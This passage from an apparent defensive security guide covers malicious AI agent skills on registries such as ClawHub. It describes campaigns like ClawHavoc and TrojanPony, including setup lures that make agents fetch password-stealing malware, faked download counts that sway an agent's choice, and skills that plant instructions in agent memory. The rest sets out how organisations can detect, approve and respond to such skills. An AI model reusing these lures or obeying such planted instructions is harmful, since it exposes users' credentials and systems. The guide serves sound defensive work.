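|---|---|---|
| 341 | 1 February | Malicious skills among the 2,857 that Koi audited |
| 1,184 | 5 February | Malicious packages that Antiy found in ClawHub's historical repository, including removed ones |
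| 824 | 16 February | Koi's updated total, after the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills |

Antiy traced its 1,184 packages to twelve accounts. Hightower6eu had 677, sakaen736jih 390 and moonshine-100rze 60, while the other nine accounts had 57 between them.

Antiy counted 798 more packages than OpenSourceMalware, which had counted 386 skills two or three days earlier. Three accounts published 773 of the extra packages. Antiy found 323 more from hightower6eu than the earlier list had, and 450 from two accounts that were not on that list. Some were probably new uploads, and others may have been older packages that users could no longer see.

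Antiy's total includes skills that Koi considered separate from ClawHavoc, such as a fake weather assistant that stole passwords for AI services, so it is not strictly a measure of ClawHavoc's size. It is also unclear how many attackers were behind the twelve accounts. Antiy says the links between the accounts need more analysis, and the security company PolySwarm thinks some accounts may originally have belonged to other people.

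### The same lure with a new server

PolySwarm reports that after ClawHub's clean-up, the attackers switched to posting malicious instructions in comments. The original method also came back. On 17 May an account published two skills for TradingView users. Both sent the agent to an outside page for a required setup step, and the page contained a disguised command that installed a password-stealing program on Macs. Unit 42 later reported the skills to ClawHub.

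Unit 42 calls the method "structurally identical" to ClawHavoc's, although the server and the malware were new. Koi had published a detailed description of the lure 15 weeks earlier, yet ClawHub's automated audit passed one of the skills and returned no verdict on the other.

The resemblance doesn't prove that the same people were responsible, since anyone could have copied the method from Koi's report. This matters little to a defender, because a search for the lure would find the skills regardless of who wrote them. ClawHavoc's original server was also still in use more than three months after its exposure, so an organisation that had blocked the address in February was still benefiting from the block in May.

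### TrojanPony outlived the account that started it

The security firm AIR described another campaign, TrojanPony, on 26 November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) summarises the findings. Since July, an attacker had been publishing "improved" copies of popular skills such as ponytail and andrej-karpathy-skills. The copies included a genuine but renamed updater for the text editor Notepad++. When the updater ran, it loaded a malicious file from the same folder, and that file installed MopsStealer, a Windows program that can steal passwords and access tokens.

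The account that first published these skills no longer existed by late November, but AIR still found the malware in 487 public repositories. IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) gives the full breakdown:

- 413 forks of the malicious skills (a fork is a copy of a repository under another GitHub account)
- 51 repositories connected with a fake PC version of the game GTA VI
- 20 genuine repositories that the attacker had hijacked
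- 3 fake AI desktop apps

Blocking the original account would have stopped none of the 487. The hijacked repositories belonged to a real developer, and one had 3,300 stars. The attacker had changed them using a stolen access token, so checking the developer's record would have wrongly suggested that they were safe.

In *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*, Zahn reports that skills.sh still listed the fake ponytail skill on 29 November, with passes from three scanners. The same malware appeared on a larger scale in December. In *Over 3,500 GitHub Repositories Distribute Mops Stealer Through Fake Software Downloads*, Baskin (2026) describes a campaign that used ordinary software as bait.

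### How waves weaken the usual signals

An account's reputation deters an attacker only if the account is hard to replace. ThreatRoundup's *214 Accounts in 39 Minutes* (2026) describes how someone opened 214 GitHub accounts on 22 November and used them two days later to publish 215 repositories disguised as Windows apps. GitHub removed 213 of the repositories within four days. By then another 270 accounts had appeared, and 267 of their repositories were still online when the person tracking them checked.

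A minimum account age would have delayed this attacker, but others acquire accounts in advance. *Hackers stockpiled hundreds of GitHub accounts for months before flooding the site* (Markovic, 2026) describes the dormant accounts behind the larger MopsStealer campaign. Both cases involved fake software, not prompts, but they are relevant to skills because ClawHub publishers need a GitHub account, and an attacker could use the same accounts there.

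Attackers can also build a clean history by publishing harmless prompts first. Three of the first 30 skills that OpenSourceMalware examined appeared harmless but came from accounts that also published malware. They could have been cover, unfinished attacks or the honest work of someone whose account an attacker had taken over.

An attacker who publishes many packages can reach many computers even if no single package is popular. The 60 packages from moonshine-100rze were still available when Antiy published its report, and they had 14,285 downloads in total, or about 238 each. A batch of near-identical listings also takes up more of a search page, which leaves less room for an honest alternative.

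A waiting period has a similar problem. It may work well against a typical malicious prompt, but in a large enough batch a few will probably go undetected until the period ends.

### The arithmetic of a wave

Suppose an attacker publishes 300 malicious prompts on the same day. People find each one independently of the others, and each week they find half of those that remain, as in the earlier model of waiting.

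| Days after publication | Malicious prompts still undetected |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 7 | 150 |
| 14 | 75 |
| 28 | 19 |

An organisation that waits four weeks would still face 19 malicious prompts, each with a month of apparently clean history. Finding the last one would take about nine weeks on average.

Now suppose that finding any one of the 300 exposes all the others. The average time to the first discovery is

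1 ÷ (n × r)

where n is the number of prompts and r is the detection rate for each. A half-life of one week gives an r of about 0.099 per day. With 300 prompts, the first discovery would take about 0.034 days on average, or 48 minutes. A single prompt published alone would last about ten days. By publishing 300 related prompts, the attacker has given defenders 300 chances to find the first one.

Real discoveries are much slower, partly because copies of the same text are not independent. If a scanner misses one copy, it will probably miss them all. In the extreme case, 300 identical prompts are no easier to find than one, and the first discovery takes about ten days. The largest publisher in the study by Liu and colleagues had 85 skills. At the rate in the example, someone should have found the first within about three hours, but they went undetected for about three months.

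The model also assumes that people start examining the prompts immediately. Koi exposed ClawHavoc quickly, but still about a day after the large batch began and five days after the first skill appeared, rather than within 48 minutes.

Some prompts are also harder to find than others. If a fifth of the 300 are so well hidden that nobody ever finds them, 75 will remain after 28 days instead of 19.

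Discovering one package in a wave protects users from the rest only if somebody looks for them and the registry removes them. The 60 packages from moonshine-100rze were still available four days after Koi's disclosure, even though ClawHub already knew about the campaign by then.

An attacker may keep publishing. If 300 new malicious prompts arrive every week and people find half of the total each week, the number still undetected settles at 600 just after each batch and 300 just before the next, so finding prompts one by one never clears the registry. Exposing whole batches could clear it, but only if each new batch shares a recognisable feature with earlier ones.

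### Grouping prompts by what they share

The 85-skill publisher gave its skills different brand names, but they shared 26 identical lines, so an investigator who found one skill could use those lines to find the rest.

Suppose a company discovers that a skill impersonating its payroll provider is malicious. It can find related skills as follows:

1. Pick out the lines that do the harm or help to conceal it, and leave out common text such as licences and standard headings.
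2. Search for those lines in every prompt the company uses, and then in the registry.
3. Open each match and confirm that it contains the harmful part.
4. Note any servers, download links and accounts in the confirmed matches, and search for those too.

A search for the 26 lines could find a skill that has a bank's name and seems unrelated to payroll. A search for the payroll skill's hash would miss it, because changing just the brand name changes the hash.

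Searching for similar behaviour would be less precise than searching for the shared text. Two of the publisher's skills lacked its usual combination of credential harvesting and remote scripts, and a few skills from other publishers had it. The shared text was in all 85 skills that Liu and colleagues knew belonged to the family, but a text search might miss members they didn't know about.

Shared text is only one kind of link, and some links are much stronger than others:

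| Link | Example | Possible innocent explanation | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same harmful lines | The 26 lines in the 85-skill family | Somebody copied the text without noticing the harm | Block every copy |
| The same server or download link | Two GitHub download links in 353 ClawHavoc skills | Both prompts use a public service, such as GitHub itself | Block the exact address, not the whole service |
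| Connected accounts | Zaycv starred aslaep123's projects, and zaycv's skills used downloads from that account | A thief is using one of the accounts | Hold everything from both accounts until someone reads it |
| Close timing | 214 accounts opened in 39 minutes | A class or company publishes many prompts at once | Look for another link before acting |

Shared servers can connect skills that look unrelated. Koi treated three skills, including polymarket-traiding-bot, as a separate campaign from ClawHavoc, the main one, because they asked users to install a different fake tool. But Koi's analysis shows that their Mac command fetched malware from the same server as ClawHavoc, and OpenSourceMalware counts them among the campaign's first skills. Moving them into ClawHavoc leaves only three of Koi's 341 malicious skills outside it and lowers the base rate of malicious skills outside the campaign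 from 0.24% to 0.12%.

Once a reviewer has confirmed that a group of skills is malicious, the finding should apply to every skill in the group. VirusTotal found that all 314 skills it examined from hightower6eu were malicious, so any other skill from that account could be treated as malicious without waiting for a separate review. Where an account's record is mixed, as zaycv's was, a temporary hold on everything it published makes more sense than a permanent block. The hold causes users little inconvenience and gives someone time to read the skills that look harmless.

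### Searching for copies already in use

Cleaning up a registry does not remove installed copies, so an organisation that hears of a new wave should search its own files the same day, including saved prompts, project repositories and agents' skills folders. For TrojanPony, AIR advises Claude Code users to look in the skills and plugins folders for a program stored next to files named gup.xml and libcurl.dll.

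Koi's Clawdex tool checks installed ClawHub skills against Koi's list of known malicious ones. It helps find copies from a published campaign, but it can't detect a skill that Koi has not flagged.

The search should also cover skills from other sources. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes an operation with about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, more than 800 of which posed as skills or MCP servers. These appeared more than 600 times across public AI registries and catalogues, so an employee could have installed one from a site that wasn't mentioned in the original warning.

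If the organisation finds a copy, it needs to know whether the harmful part ran, because deleting the skill won't remove malware it has already installed. For TrojanPony, Zahn recommends reinstalling Windows and using a clean device to change every password and token that was on the infected computer. The user should also check their GitHub account for changes they didn't make, because this attacker used a stolen token to spread the malware.

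Deleting a plain prompt that has no tools is usually enough to stop further harm, but someone should still review important work that relied on it. For example, a prompt that favoured one supplier may have influenced a purchase months ago.

### Avoiding false accusations

Honest authors often copy from one another, so similar text can point to the wrong person. A tool that grouped skills by overall similarity would have put the honest author of the original PowerPoint skill with the attacker who copied it. The search should use only what the attacker added.

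Searching for common text can also produce more false matches than real ones. Suppose a registry has 30 malicious skills built on a popular setup template, and 1% of its 10,000 harmless skills use the same template. A search for the template returns 130 skills, of which 100 (77%) are harmless.

Checking a skill's source can prevent some of these mistakes. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found that scanners that ignore the surrounding repository can greatly overestimate how many skills are malicious. They also found attackers hijacking skills in abandoned GitHub repositories, so the name on a malicious skill may belong to someone who had stopped maintaining it.

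The owners of TrojanPony's 413 forks pose a similar problem. Some may be working with the attacker, while others may have wanted a better version of ponytail. Every fork that contains the malware is dangerous, but that doesn't show what its owner intended.

An organisation should keep its decision about a file separate from any judgement of the author. It can block a suspicious file immediately because a block is easy to reverse. It should record which lines in the file are harmful, without labelling the author an attacker. If the author seems genuine, a reviewer can write to them privately at an independently confirmed address and quote the lines.

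Publicly calling someone an attacker requires stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues withheld authors' names even for skills they had confirmed as malicious, and they left ambiguous security tools to the registries' maintainers. A company that shares its findings could reasonably do the same.

### When attackers vary their text

An attacker can avoid an exact text search by rewording every prompt, which is easy with a language model. Antiy suspects that AI wrote the documentation in the ClawHavoc skills, which ran to between 500 and 700 lines.

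Changing every part of an attack between waves takes more work than reusing some of it. The TradingView skills used a new server and new malware but the same lure as before. TrojanPony moved from fake skills to desktop apps and a game, but kept the disguised Notepad++ updater. A defender can't know in advance which part an attacker will reuse, so it helps to record several features of each wave.

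A language model can also compare the actions that prompts call for, regardless of wording. A reviewer could have it look for any skill that requires users to install a program from an outside page before they start. This would find reworded versions of the ClawHavoc lure, but also many legitimate skills that need other software, so someone would have to read the results before blocking anything.

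Grouping is useful even if it misses part of a wave. Suppose one discovery quickly exposes 240 of the 300 prompts in the earlier example, but the attacker has varied the other 60 enough to hide the connection. If people find half of the remaining prompts each week, 15 are left after 14 days and about 4 after 28. Without grouping, 75 would be left after 14 days and about 19 after 28.

Plain prompts are harder to group because they rarely come with files or servers, and an attacker can reword all of the instructions. But a prompt that promotes a product has to identify it somehow. If a reviewer finds one prompt that secretly favours a supplier, searching the prompt library for that supplier's name may find others, even if they share no other words.

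## Making and recording the approval decision

After the checks, someone has to decide whether the organisation will use the prompt, and for what. Some findings should stop the process until someone resolves them. Others only make malice more or less likely, and the reviewer has to weigh them along with the prompt's value and the damage it could do.

### Gates and odds

A gate is a condition that a prompt must meet, however good the rest of the evidence looks.

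| Finding that stops approval | Why good signs can't outweigh it | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can trace the prompt to a source | There is no author whose record could count in its favour | Find the source, or write a new version in-house |
| The copy differs from the original and nobody can explain why | The author's reputation doesn't cover lines that somebody else added | Explain every difference, or use the original |
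| The agent fetches instructions that nobody in the organisation has approved | The reviewer hasn't seen what the agent will follow | Save and read a copy, or remove the link |

A points system would have rated the altered PowerPoint skill too highly, because it would have given far more points for the 484 genuine lines and respected original author than it could have deducted for the three added lines.

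An organisation can relax the rule about untraced sources for a prompt that someone reads in full and pastes into a chat window that has no access to tools. A prompt from an author with a stable pseudonym and their own repository satisfies the rule, because the reviewer knows where it came from.

Most other evidence, including the author's record, users' comments, a waiting period with no reported problems and clean scans, only changes how likely it is that a prompt is safe. Xiong and Zhang conclude that neither a single scanner nor a majority vote of scanners can replace human judgement, so "two of three scanners passed it" is not a sound rule for approval.

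### Counting one manipulation once

Silverfort's fake downloads also raised a skill's search rank, and an agent then chose the skill. A reviewer who treated the download count, the search rank and the agent's choice as three independent good signs would have been mistaken, because all three resulted from the fake downloads.

Suppose a prompt starts with a 2% chance of being malicious, and each of three good signs is twice as common among harmless prompts as among malicious ones. If the signs are independent, the chance falls to about 0.25%. If one action produced all three, they count as one sign, and the chance falls only to about 1%. If any attacker can take that action for a few dollars, the chance stays close to 2%.

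To avoid this mistake, the reviewer can write down what an attacker would have to do to produce each sign, then count signs that need the same action as one. Even figures from two registries may be linked. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a guide from a software security nonprofit, describes an attacker who publishes a skill on a lightly scanned registry, then uses its install count there to promote it on a more trusted one.

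OWASP recommends that registries display install counts beside the publisher's trust level, but it also reports that five of the seven most downloaded skills on ClawHub were malware at the height of the ClawHavoc campaign. An install count is more useful as a rough guide to how many people an attack might affect than as evidence of safety.

### Setting the level of assurance by reach

Koc and colleagues argue that trust in a skill depends on its declared purpose, the authority it requests and the setting in which the agent works. A reviewer may therefore need to audit a skill fully in one setting even if a brief check of the same text was enough in another.

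| What the prompt can reach | Typical case | Minimum before approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Low:** only the text of an answer, which a person checks | A copied prompt in a chat window without tools | One person reads all of it and saves a copy |
| **Medium:** internal files, or every session of an assistant | A rules file, a template that software fetches, or a skill without scripts | A traced source, a comparison with the original, one careful reader, a pinned copy and a waiting period |
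| **High:** passwords, customer data or a shell, where an agent can run almost any command | A skill that updates accounts or installs software | Everything required for medium reach, plus an identified publisher, two independent readers, a test run and restricted access |

The reviewer has to work out from the files what a skill can access or run, because authors seldom declare it. Among the 6,309 listings in *Beyond Maliciousness*, half showed signs that they could run shell commands, 35% that they could read files, 31% that they could use the network and 13% that they could access credentials. The sample leaves out the most and least popular skills, so these percentages don't describe a whole registry.

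Authors can list the tools a skill uses, but only 770 of the 6,061 listings with readable settings included such a list, and 59% of those understated what their files could do. In at least one major agent, a skill can still use tools that aren't listed, and the listed ones run without confirmation prompts, so a longer list means less supervision.

OWASP has proposed a standard skill format with a risk tier from L0 (safe) to L3 (destructive), which would let organisations apply rules automatically. This could save time when authors are honest, but a malicious author would choose a low tier, so the organisation should assign the tier itself.

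Anthropic advises reviewers to consider the combined risk when a skill both reads files and uses the network, since it could then send a private document elsewhere. If the files are confidential, such a skill has high reach even without a password.

Li and colleagues point out that a skill doesn't have to state what it needs, so neither a user nor an auditing tool can tell whether a restriction is adequate. A practical answer is to start with almost no access and add a permission only when a real task fails without it.

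### A worked decision

A company is considering a skill that matches supplier invoices with payments. It expects the skill to save $5,000 a year. The skill needs a password for the accounting system, and the company estimates that a malicious version could cost it $500,000. These figures are illustrative.

break-even chance of malice = yearly benefit ÷ possible loss = $5,000 ÷ $500,000 = 1%

Above 1%, the expected loss is larger than the benefit. The formula assumes that a malicious skill would cause the whole loss within the year.

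The skill has few users, so the company starts from the slow-detection case in the earlier model of waiting. After four weeks without reports, the chance that the skill is malicious has fallen only from 2% to 1.6%. The expected loss is $8,000, so the skill fails the check.

Two people read a third-party prompt line by line and find nothing wrong. Suppose such a review catches 80% of malicious prompts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones.

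- A clean result appears for 20% of malicious prompts and 90% of harmless ones.
- The likelihood ratio is 20 ÷ 90, or about 0.22.
- Before the review, the odds of malice are 1.6 to 98.4, or about 1 to 62.
- After it, they are about 1 to 277.

The chance of malice is now about 0.4% and the expected loss about $1,800, so the skill passes.

The company could also reduce the possible loss by giving the agent a separate account that can read one ledger but cannot make payments, and by blocking connections to all other addresses. If this cuts the possible loss to $50,000, the break-even point rises to 10%, and the skill would have passed at 1.6% even without the line-by-line review.

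That result depends on the restrictions working. *Case Study* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends asking the agent to do things the restrictions should prevent, such as opening a forbidden file, and checking that it fails.

### If the inputs are wrong

Each row changes the example after the clean review in the way described and leaves everything else the same.

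| Change to the example | Chance of malice | Break-even point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1% | Pass |
| The review catches only 40% of malicious prompts | 1.1% | 1% | Fail |
| A known campaign raises the chance before the review to 10% | 2.4% | 1% | Fail |
| The possible loss is $2 million | 0.4% | 0.25% | Fail |
| An employee could write an equally good skill for $1,000 | 0.4% | 0.2% | Fail |
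| Restricted access cuts the possible loss to $50,000 | 0.4% | 10% | Pass |

The row about an employee's version fails because the outside skill now saves only the $1,000 that version would cost to write. For short prompts, this will often be enough to decide whether to approve the skill.

The 80% detection rate is the least well-supported number in the example, since few organisations have measured how often their reviewers catch altered prompts. A company could test its reviewers by mixing altered prompts with harmless ones. But if they caught eight of ten altered prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, and at 44% the skill would only just break even.

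Restricting access makes the decision much less sensitive to these guesses. Even if a campaign raised the chance that a prompt was malicious to 10% before the review, and the reviewers caught only 40% of malicious prompts, the chance after a clean review would be 6.9%, still below the 10% break-even point. Few companies would knowingly run a skill with a 7% chance of being malicious, and their caution would be justified if the $50,000 figure left out harm to their customers. A company that could not survive the loss should also set its limit well below the formula's break-even point.

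The benefit is easier to measure. NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* describes tests in which agents attempt the same tasks with and without a skill. If the skill doesn't improve the results, NVIDIA considers it unready for release, however well it scores on security. The same rule makes sense for buyers, because a skill that provides no benefit isn't worth any risk that it's malicious.

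### What published guidance asks about the source

All eight steps in Anthropic's review checklist concern what the skill contains or does, not who wrote it. The checklist therefore works equally well for skills from unknown authors and from colleagues, which Anthropic wants reviewed in the same way. But a reviewer who follows only these steps could miss an impersonation that checking the publisher's account would reveal.

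OWASP asks reviewers to check much more: the age of the publisher's signing key, how often the key has changed, when the account was opened and what it has done since. OWASP also wants users to reject every unsigned skill. This rule would have excluded everything on ClawHub, which lacked signing.

NVIDIA publishes a skill card with each of its verified skills, listing the skill's developer, licence, dependencies and known risks. Other publishers can use the template, and software can fill in the required fields for a person to check. A card from an unknown publisher is still only that publisher's own account of the skill. NVIDIA argues that knowing who uploaded a skill is not enough and that users should be able to verify the files after downloading them.

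In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US issued joint guidance on agentic AI (CISA, 2026). The Australian edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), recommends taking third-party components only from trusted sources and restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions, but its advice on components doesn't define a trusted source.

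IMDA defines a trusted skill as one whose source code is open to inspection, whose maintainer is a known publisher "and/or" whose origin is verifiable through build records. The "and/or" is a weakness because it lets a skill qualify on open source code alone, and the altered PowerPoint skill was also open to inspection. CSA Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) is stricter and calls for trusted sources with verifiable provenance. That advice appears in its list for individuals, while its list for organisations concentrates on limiting and monitoring the agent.

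| Guidance | Who published it? | What is their history? | Is this the right version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not in the checklist | Not in the checklist | Pinning and checksums |
| OWASP | A verified signing identity | Age and activity of the account and key | Hashes and signatures |
| NVIDIA | The owner named on the skill card | Not among its review questions | A signature over the whole folder |
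| ASD's ACSC and partners | A "trusted" source | Not in the advice on components | An approved list of versions |
| IMDA | A known publisher, as one option | Recent maintenance | Build records, as one option |

These approaches work fairly well together. An organisation can use OWASP's questions to adjust its estimate of how risky a prompt is, Anthropic's checklist to read the files, and the six agencies' approved list to enforce the decision. Account age and a missing signature deserve little weight by themselves.

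### A one-page approval record

The record should let a colleague who wasn't involved see what the organisation approved and why. OWASP's suggested inventory includes the installer's identity and the latest scan, while Anthropic's includes the purpose, owner and dependencies. The example below draws on both and adds permitted uses and an expiry date.

| Field | Example for the invoice skill |
|---|---|
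| Source | Repository address, publisher's account, and the page on the publisher's own site that names the account |
| Exact version | Version 1.4.2, its commit, and a SHA-256 hash for each of its six files |
| Gates | Source traced; files match the original; the agent fetches no instructions |
| Evidence | Two clean readings; one test run; four weeks without reports |
| Accepted findings | A scanner warned about password access. The company accepts this because the account is read-only |
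| Estimate | 0.4% chance of malice; $50,000 possible loss with restricted access |
| People | Two reviewers, the finance director who approved it, and the employee who now owns it |
| Permitted uses | Matching invoices in the finance team's agent. No payments and no other agents |
| Locations | Two named computers |
| Expiry date | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the version, publisher, owner or access changes |

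NVIDIA also expects its teams to record why they accept a high-risk finding. Without that record, the next reviewer has to investigate the same warning again or, worse, assume that somebody already investigated it.

The approver should be someone accountable for any loss the skill causes, not the person who most wants to use it. Each skill also needs an owner, because people leave the organization. OWASP describes a skill that stays active with a former employee's credentials because nobody was responsible for removing it.

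An expiry date ensures that somebody reviews the prompt again even if nothing seems to have changed. Three months is reasonable for high-reach prompts and a year for medium-reach ones, though no study supports these exact periods. Renewal can be quick if the hashes still match. The owner searches for new warnings, runs a current scanner and checks that the team still uses the prompt. A low-reach prompt needs only the saved text, its address and the name of the person who read it.

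### A lighter procedure for small organisations

A company of five people can't run two independent audits for every skill, but it can avoid most of the situations that call for them:

1. Rewrite outside prompts in-house where possible, and use the new text.
2. Keep every approved prompt in one shared repository, and install only from there.
3. Have someone other than the person who found the prompt read every file.
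4. Write five lines beside it: source, hash, reader, permitted uses and expiry date.
5. Refuse skills that need passwords or a shell, unless the publisher is well known and the company can restrict access.

In *How to Keep the AI Agent Skills Inventory Honest*, Trent (2026) recommends a similar arrangement based on Git, the tool most developers already use to track changes. A named reviewer checks every change against a short security checklist, and installations use an exact commit. Trent estimates that most teams get 80% of the value this way without any new infrastructure. The figure is a practitioner's impression, but the approach takes little effort to try.

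Someone who works alone has no second reader. Rereading the raw text a day later is a poor substitute, so it makes sense to be stricter about what the prompt can access.

### When someone reports an approved prompt

The owner should suspend the prompt before finding out whether the report is true. In the invoice example, suspension costs about $14 a day in lost savings. With a possible loss of $500,000, it is worthwhile if the chance of that loss on a given day is above roughly 1 in 36,000. The owner can then take these steps:

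1. **Isolate the agent** at every location in the record, and save its logs and a copy of the prompt.
2. **Compare the hashes** with those in the report. If they differ, look for the reported lines in the approved copy.
3. **Find out whether the harmful part ran**, using the logs and the list of permitted uses.
4. **Replace every password and token** that the agent could reach, working from a clean device.
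5. **Rebuild the agent's environment** from a copy made before the prompt arrived.
6. **Warn colleagues and the registry**, and search for related prompts.
7. **Correct the record**, including any evidence that turned out to be wrong.

Isolation comes before changing passwords because malware that is still running could steal the new ones too. IMDA advises replacing credentials as soon as a third-party skill proves malicious, without waiting for signs of misuse.

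Restarting the agent is not enough to clean up after a malicious skill. OWASP describes malicious skills that write instructions into the agent's memory or into SOUL.md, the file that defines an OpenClaw agent's identity. Those instructions remain after the user removes the skill. CSA Singapore extends the clean-up to stored memory, the databases an agent searches and any connected services. A plain prompt in a chat window needs little of this clean-up.

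These steps are much easier to follow if someone has practised them. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that three US agencies issued ten voluntary practices in October, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. A small company can rehearse in an hour by picking one approved skill and trying to find and disable every copy.

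If the report is false, the owner can restore the same version and note what the investigation found. If it is true, the reviewers should work out which check could have caught the problem and recheck other prompts they approved on similar evidence. A malicious prompt that two careful readers missed is a good reason to lower the assumed 80% detection rate, and some prompts approved earlier may no longer pass at the lower rate.
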